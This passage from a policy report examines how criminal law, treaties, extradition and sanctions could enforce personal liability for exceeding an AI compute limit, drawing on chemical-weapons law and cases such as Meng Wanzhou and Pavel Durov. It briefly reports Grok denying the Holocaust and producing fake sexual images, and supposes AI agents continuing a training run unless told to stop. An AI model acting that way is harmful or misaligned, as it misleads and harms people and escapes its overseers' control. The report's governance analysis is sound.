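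These people were all objecting to lawful work, so their behavior is only a rough guide to how they would respond to a criminal law. Their choices do not show that Coxon, who resigned, feared prison or that Hubinger, who stayed, would help with an illegal run.

### Stopping a project by arresting its leader

Besides deterring people, prison can incapacitate them, meaning it physically prevents them from committing the crime, whatever they fear or believe. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A year later, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. This interrupted his work, but he returned to gene-editing research after his release in 2022.

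A judge can restrict defendants before trial. In August 2023, the judge in Bankman-Fried's case jailed him for apparently trying to influence witnesses, two months before the trial began. A judge could bar an AI founder awaiting trial from contacting the company's engineers or using its chips, and jail the founder for disobeying. Long delays, such as the 30 months Ding waited for his sentence, would then matter much less.

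An arrest stops the project only if the project depends on the person arrested. Binance stayed in business after Zhao resigned and went to prison. An AI company with a trained team and a loyal deputy could also carry on, and AI agents might continue a run if nobody told them to stop. Cutting off the company's access to chips is usually quicker and does not require proof of anyone's guilt. Arrest is most useful when a founder has already defied an order to stop or controls chips that the regulator cannot find.

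Arrest can also change a company's behavior without stopping its work. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, over crimes that people had committed on it. Although Durov had long presented himself as a defender of privacy, Telegram announced within a month, before any trial, that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of rule-breakers in response to valid legal requests. Durov said the company had already been doing this in many countries, so the change may have been smaller than it looked.

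Incapacitation can also deter true believers, because it threatens the project they care about. A founder who thinks only their company can build superintelligence safely might accept five years in prison after succeeding, but has good reason to fear an arrest halfway through a training run, because the rival they trust least could then win the race.

### Whom the threat plausibly moves

| Group | Likely effect of the threat of prison | Main reason |
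|---|---|---|
| Founders who believe their success will save humanity | Small, unless an arrest would stop the project | No sentence outweighs the expected benefit |
| Founders who mainly want wealth or status | Fairly large | They have a great deal to lose, though they may hope for a pardon |
| Research heads and other senior managers | Moderate to large | They may share the founder's beliefs but are less likely to win a pardon |
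| Engineers | Large, if the law protects those who report | They gain less from the run and can work elsewhere |
| Investors, lawyers and cloud staff | Large | They gain little from the crime |

These ratings are judgments, and the one for research heads is the least certain. Research heads often joined a company because they agreed with its founder, and they could stop a training run more easily than almost anyone else.

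## Enforcing personal liability across borders and under a treaty

A treaty can oblige governments to punish people who exceed a compute limit, but each government must pass its own criminal law, then catch the suspect or persuade another country to hand them over. Most governments have been willing to pass the criminal laws that earlier treaties required, but much less willing to surrender important people. A government that ordered an illegal training run is also very unlikely to prosecute anyone for it.

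### What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, the organization that oversees the convention, requires each member to pass criminal laws that cover people and companies on its territory, as well as its citizens anywhere in the world. Belgium, for example, has to be able to prosecute a Belgian chemist who makes nerve gas in a country outside the convention.

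Congress met this duty with section 229 of title 18, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* (2011) reproduces. The section makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. It applies to anyone in the United States, to Americans abroad, and to attacks overseas on Americans or US government property. A judge can impose any number of years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if the crime kills someone. Companies count as "persons", so prosecutors can charge both a company and its staff.

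A compute law would need similar wording about conduct abroad, because American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Without that wording, an American research head could run an illegal training job in a foreign data center and argue that the law did not apply there.

### How many countries passed the laws

The convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts how many member states have passed the laws it requires:

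| Member states with | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| A law with all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law covering citizens abroad | 122 | 132, plus 9 in part |
| No law, or none reported | 47 | 27 |

After 28 years, about a third of the treaty's 193 members still lacked a complete law, and a similar share could not fully apply their criminal law to citizens abroad. If an AI treaty did no better, researchers from those countries could move to a country outside the treaty and break the limit without committing a crime under their home country's law. The figures are approximate because countries report on themselves, and only 9 of the 27 without a law answered the latest questionnaire.

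Only a few countries have large AI industries, so negotiators could delay the treaty's start until all of them had passed the laws it requires. They would also need an arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips and has indicted people for smuggling them, but is not a member of the United Nations.

Keeping the laws up to date may be harder than passing them. Changes to the convention's list of most tightly controlled chemicals took effect for every member in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 members had written the changes into their own law. Another 12 were working on it, and the rest had not acted or had not told the OPCW. A compute limit would go out of date much faster. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a fifth each year, as in the earlier example, developers would need only 1/3,125 as much after five years.

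Some countries copy the convention's list of chemicals into their statutes, while others refer to it. An AI treaty should require its members' statutes to refer to the treaty's current limit, so that members do not need a new statute each time the limit changes.

### Why prosecutors rarely use them

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the government had identified only a handful of prosecutions under section 229, most of which involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances.

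The facts of *Bond* were very different. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her best friend pregnant. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*.

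The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Bond. The majority found no clear sign that Congress had meant to cover local assaults, and said the government's reading would criminalize a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Rietiker, 2014) points out that Congress had copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. Negotiators write broad definitions so that governments cannot evade them, but courts are reluctant to imprison people under laws that broad. A treaty ban on "dangerous AI" could run into the same problem, unlike a numerical compute limit.

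Rietiker also argues that the convention obliges states to have a criminal law but not to prosecute every violation. A government could therefore pass the required law and never enforce it.

Still, the small number of cases does not mean that the convention has failed, since few people have a reason to make chemical weapons and prosecutors can often use other laws. In 2019 an Antwerp court used EU sanctions law to convict three Belgian companies over the export to Syria of 168 tons of isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. The court also sentenced one manager to 12 months in prison and gave another a suspended sentence of four months, according to Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019).

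Duane Morris reports that a Dutch court convicted a manager over exports of acetone to Syria but acquitted the company because its owners had wound it up before the prosecution began. Cases like this are a practical reason to hold individuals liable across borders, since the owners of an AI start-up could dissolve it after an illegal training run, but its managers could still stand trial.

### Resolution 1540

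The UN Security Council can require countries to pass criminal laws faster than a treaty can. In April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing on nuclear technology, the Council adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every country, including those that never joined the relevant treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

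The resolution leaves the penalties to each country, and the committee that monitors it cannot punish a government that does nothing. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a resolution on AI with the same definition would not cover scientists in a government project. The United States and China could each veto such a resolution, so it could extend an agreement between them to other countries but could not replace that agreement.

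### What an AI treaty would have to add

Countries normally extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. Suppose one country limits training runs to 10^24 operations and another limits them to 10^25. If an engineer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations in the first country and then moves to the second, the second country would probably refuse extradition because the training run was legal under its own law. The same could happen if both countries set the same limit but only one counted the operations used to generate synthetic training data. The treaty therefore has to set the limit, the counting method and the required state of mind.

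A treaty should also oblige each member to either extradite a suspect or consider prosecuting them at home. The 1970 convention against aircraft hijacking contains this duty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention only requires its members to cooperate and give legal assistance. The duty matters because many countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes no duty to impose criminal penalties or extradite.

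Extradition to some treaty members may be unlawful, however good the treaty is. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not send a Taiwanese fraud suspect to China because of the risk of torture or other ill-treatment in detention. A European country holding a suspect wanted by China for a compute violation would probably have to try that person itself, using evidence from China.

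International inspectors could supply some of the evidence, but inspection findings rarely meet the standard of a criminal trial. In 2020 an OPCW team concluded that members of the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in 2017. The team's standard was what an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably believe, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020) explains that the team was not a judicial body, and that its information could give prosecutors useful background but would not be sufficient proof on its own. The OPCW (2026) also offers to help its member states investigate and prosecute non-state actors.

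AI inspectors could collect better evidence because they could monitor a data center before anyone broke the limit. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments give inspectors a register of large chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days. The treaty should let inspectors testify and give prosecutors certified copies of such registers and of meter readings. International inspectors usually have legal immunity, so their agency would have to waive it.

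Chip records would not show who ordered the run, so the police would need the company's messages, which they should get with their own warrant. If company staff had to answer an inspector's questions, American prosecutors might be unable to use the answers against them, for the same reason that compelled interviews caused trouble in the Deutsche Bank case. Governments would want inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential unless they suspected a violation.

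### Meng Wanzhou

Arresting a prominent executive can cause a dispute between governments even when the request is valid and the evidence is strong. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. She was the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the daughter of its founder. American prosecutors accused her of lying to the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. They based the accusation partly on slides she had presented to a bank executive in 2013.

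Nine days later, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in Meng's case if it would help him get a trade deal with China, which allowed her lawyers to argue that the case was political.

They also argued that Canada could not extradite her because it had no equivalent sanctions on Iran. In May 2020 a judge rejected this, ruling that the alleged offense was essentially fraud, which is a crime in both countries. The hearings continued for another 15 months. In September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and later drop them. Meng accepted a statement of facts that described what she had told the bank as untrue, but pleaded not guilty. She flew home that day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor after more than 1,000 days in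 detention.

Canada bore much of the harm from another country's case. A small country might therefore find a reason not to arrest the head of a leading Chinese or American AI company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared another arrest like the one in Canada.

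A treaty would make an arrest easier to defend. Meng's case arose from American sanctions that China had never accepted, whereas a Chinese executive who broke a shared compute limit would also have broken Chinese law. The other members could promise to respond together if a government took hostages, but such promises would be expensive to keep against a country as important to world trade as China.

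### Pavel Durov and Elon Musk

France has pursued the leaders of two foreign technology companies over what happened on their services. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram and a citizen of both France and Russia, flew to Paris in August 2024, so France did not need to have him extradited. Judges placed him under formal investigation for offenses including complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions, which carries up to ten years in prison. They barred him from leaving France but lifted the travel restrictions in November 2025.

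In July 2026 the judges questioned Durov for a fourth time, for more than six hours, according to Российская газета's *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026). His lawyers said nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence for the accusations. They had also complained to French and European courts, according to Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*.

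Elon Musk has been much harder to reach. In January 2025 Paris prosecutors began investigating his social network X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. They widened the investigation after X's chatbot, Grok, denied facts about the Holocaust and produced fake sexual images of real people. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. Musk did not attend. The US Justice Department had reportedly refused to help, calling the investigation an attempt to regulate an American platform through prosecution.

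France would probably struggle to extradite Musk even if it charged him. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but protected speech in the United States, so that part of the case would fail the dual criminality rule. Sharing child sexual abuse images is a crime in both countries, but prosecutors would have to connect Musk personally to what Grok produced. As of early December 2026, neither Musk nor Durov is publicly known to have stood trial in these cases.

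### How Chinese law treats "directly responsible" people

China has no compute limit, but its laws routinely provide for punishing individuals along with their companies. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, a company that neglects its security duties can be fined 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Managers and other staff who are "directly responsible" can be fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The amendment also mentions AI for the first time, promising support for research and stronger monitoring of risks.

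Regulators have used similar powers against top executives. In 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for violating data laws, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan (about $150,000) each. Because both executives were so rich, their fines were mainly a public reprimand.

When a company commits a crime under China's Criminal Law, courts generally fine the company and punish the people directly responsible. One offense covers internet companies that neglect their security duties, ignore a regulator's order to fix the problem and cause serious consequences. The responsible staff can go to prison for up to three years. As with the proposed offense of disobeying an order to stop training, people receive a warning before they face prison.

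| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When a company commits a crime | The law normally calls for punishing the directly responsible people too | Prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone |
| Fines on staff for a company's security failures | Up to 1 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | None under the state AI laws described earlier |
| Main weakness | Courts answer to the Communist Party | Prosecutors often charge nobody |

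On paper, the Chinese rule would close the gap Garrett found in American settlements, where prosecutors usually charged no individuals. But "directly responsible" can describe a technician as easily as a chief executive, and officials have wide discretion over whom to blame. Chinese courts convict more than 99 percent of defendants, so if a court blamed an illegal run on one junior engineer, other governments might not trust the verdict.

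### When the government ordered the run

The duty to extradite or prosecute works badly when the suspect worked for the government that has to choose. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyans in 1991. Libya argued that a treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try the men itself instead of handing them over. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 1999 Libya surrendered both men for trial by a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The court convicted one, an intelligence officer, and acquitted the other.

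Pressure eventually worked on Libya, but it took more than seven years. The United States and China are far more powerful, and either could veto UN sanctions. Russia, which has the same veto, has never surrendered the two men British prosecutors charged in 2018 over a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. If a major power secretly exceeded the limit, indicting its scientists would do little to stop the project, so the other members would have to respond to its government, for example by cutting off its supply of chips.

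Officials may also have immunity. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had broken international law by issuing an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister. Less senior officials generally have immunity abroad for official acts, although many courts make exceptions for crimes such as torture. Exceeding a compute limit is not a crime of that kind, so a scientist in a government laboratory might be immune. The founder of a private company would probably not be immune just because the government had tolerated the run.

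The treaty's members could waive this immunity among themselves. They could also bar the defense of following orders, as Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* does. A national law of this kind is effective against a country's own officials, but it can't remove an immunity that international law gives to another country's officials.

Another country can sometimes prosecute when the home state does not. *Austrian court convicts 2 former Syrian officials of abuse* (Hallam, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Vienna court convicted two former Syrian security officials, including a former intelligence chief in Raqqa, of offenses that included torture. But the intelligence chief had held that post from 2011 to 2013, more than a decade before the conviction, and Austria could try him only because he had moved there. An AI treaty could give every member the power to try suspects found on its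 territory, which would at least limit where scientists from a secret project could safely live.

Researchers can also move to a country that has not joined the treaty, but some courts will try them in their absence. In June 2026 a Brussels court sentenced a man believed to be abroad to six years in prison for his part in a network that secretly exported goods to Russia. The main defendant received five years, partly suspended, according to WTAQ. US courts can't begin a trial without the defendant, so US prosecutors would have to wait for an arrest.

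### Travel bans and asset freezes

If a government cannot arrest someone, it can still punish them by freezing their assets and refusing them entry. It can impose these sanctions within days and without a conviction. They might work well against AI researchers who want to attend foreign conferences, keep savings in dollars or rent American cloud computers.

An American asset freeze has effects well beyond the United States, because foreign banks and companies fear losing access to the American market. After the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025, he lost accounts with companies such as Amazon and Airbnb and had trouble with European banks. But sanctions do not always change behavior. When the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then the leader of Hong Kong, in 2020, no bank would serve her and she said she kept piles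 of cash at home. She stayed in office for almost two more years and did not reverse the policies that led to the sanctions.

Sanctions would probably affect the founder of a state-backed AI project even less, because the government could pay the founder in local currency and supply chips from its own stock. Sanctions would be more effective against suppliers and junior researchers, who have more to lose abroad and less protection at home.

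Imposing sanctions quickly also makes mistakes more likely. In 2024 an EU court annulled the original sanctions on the Russian businessmen Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman for lack of sufficient evidence, about two years after the EU imposed them. Governments can also use the same tools against regulators. In December 2025 the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped write Europe's rules for online platforms. A treaty could reduce the risk of retaliation by limiting sanctions to people an independent panel has linked to a violation.

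A public travel ban can also prevent an arrest. Meng and Durov were both arrested because they traveled, and neither would have been if they had known they faced arrest. A government that wants to try an AI founder may do better to keep its arrest warrant secret and reserve travel bans for people unlikely to visit anyway.
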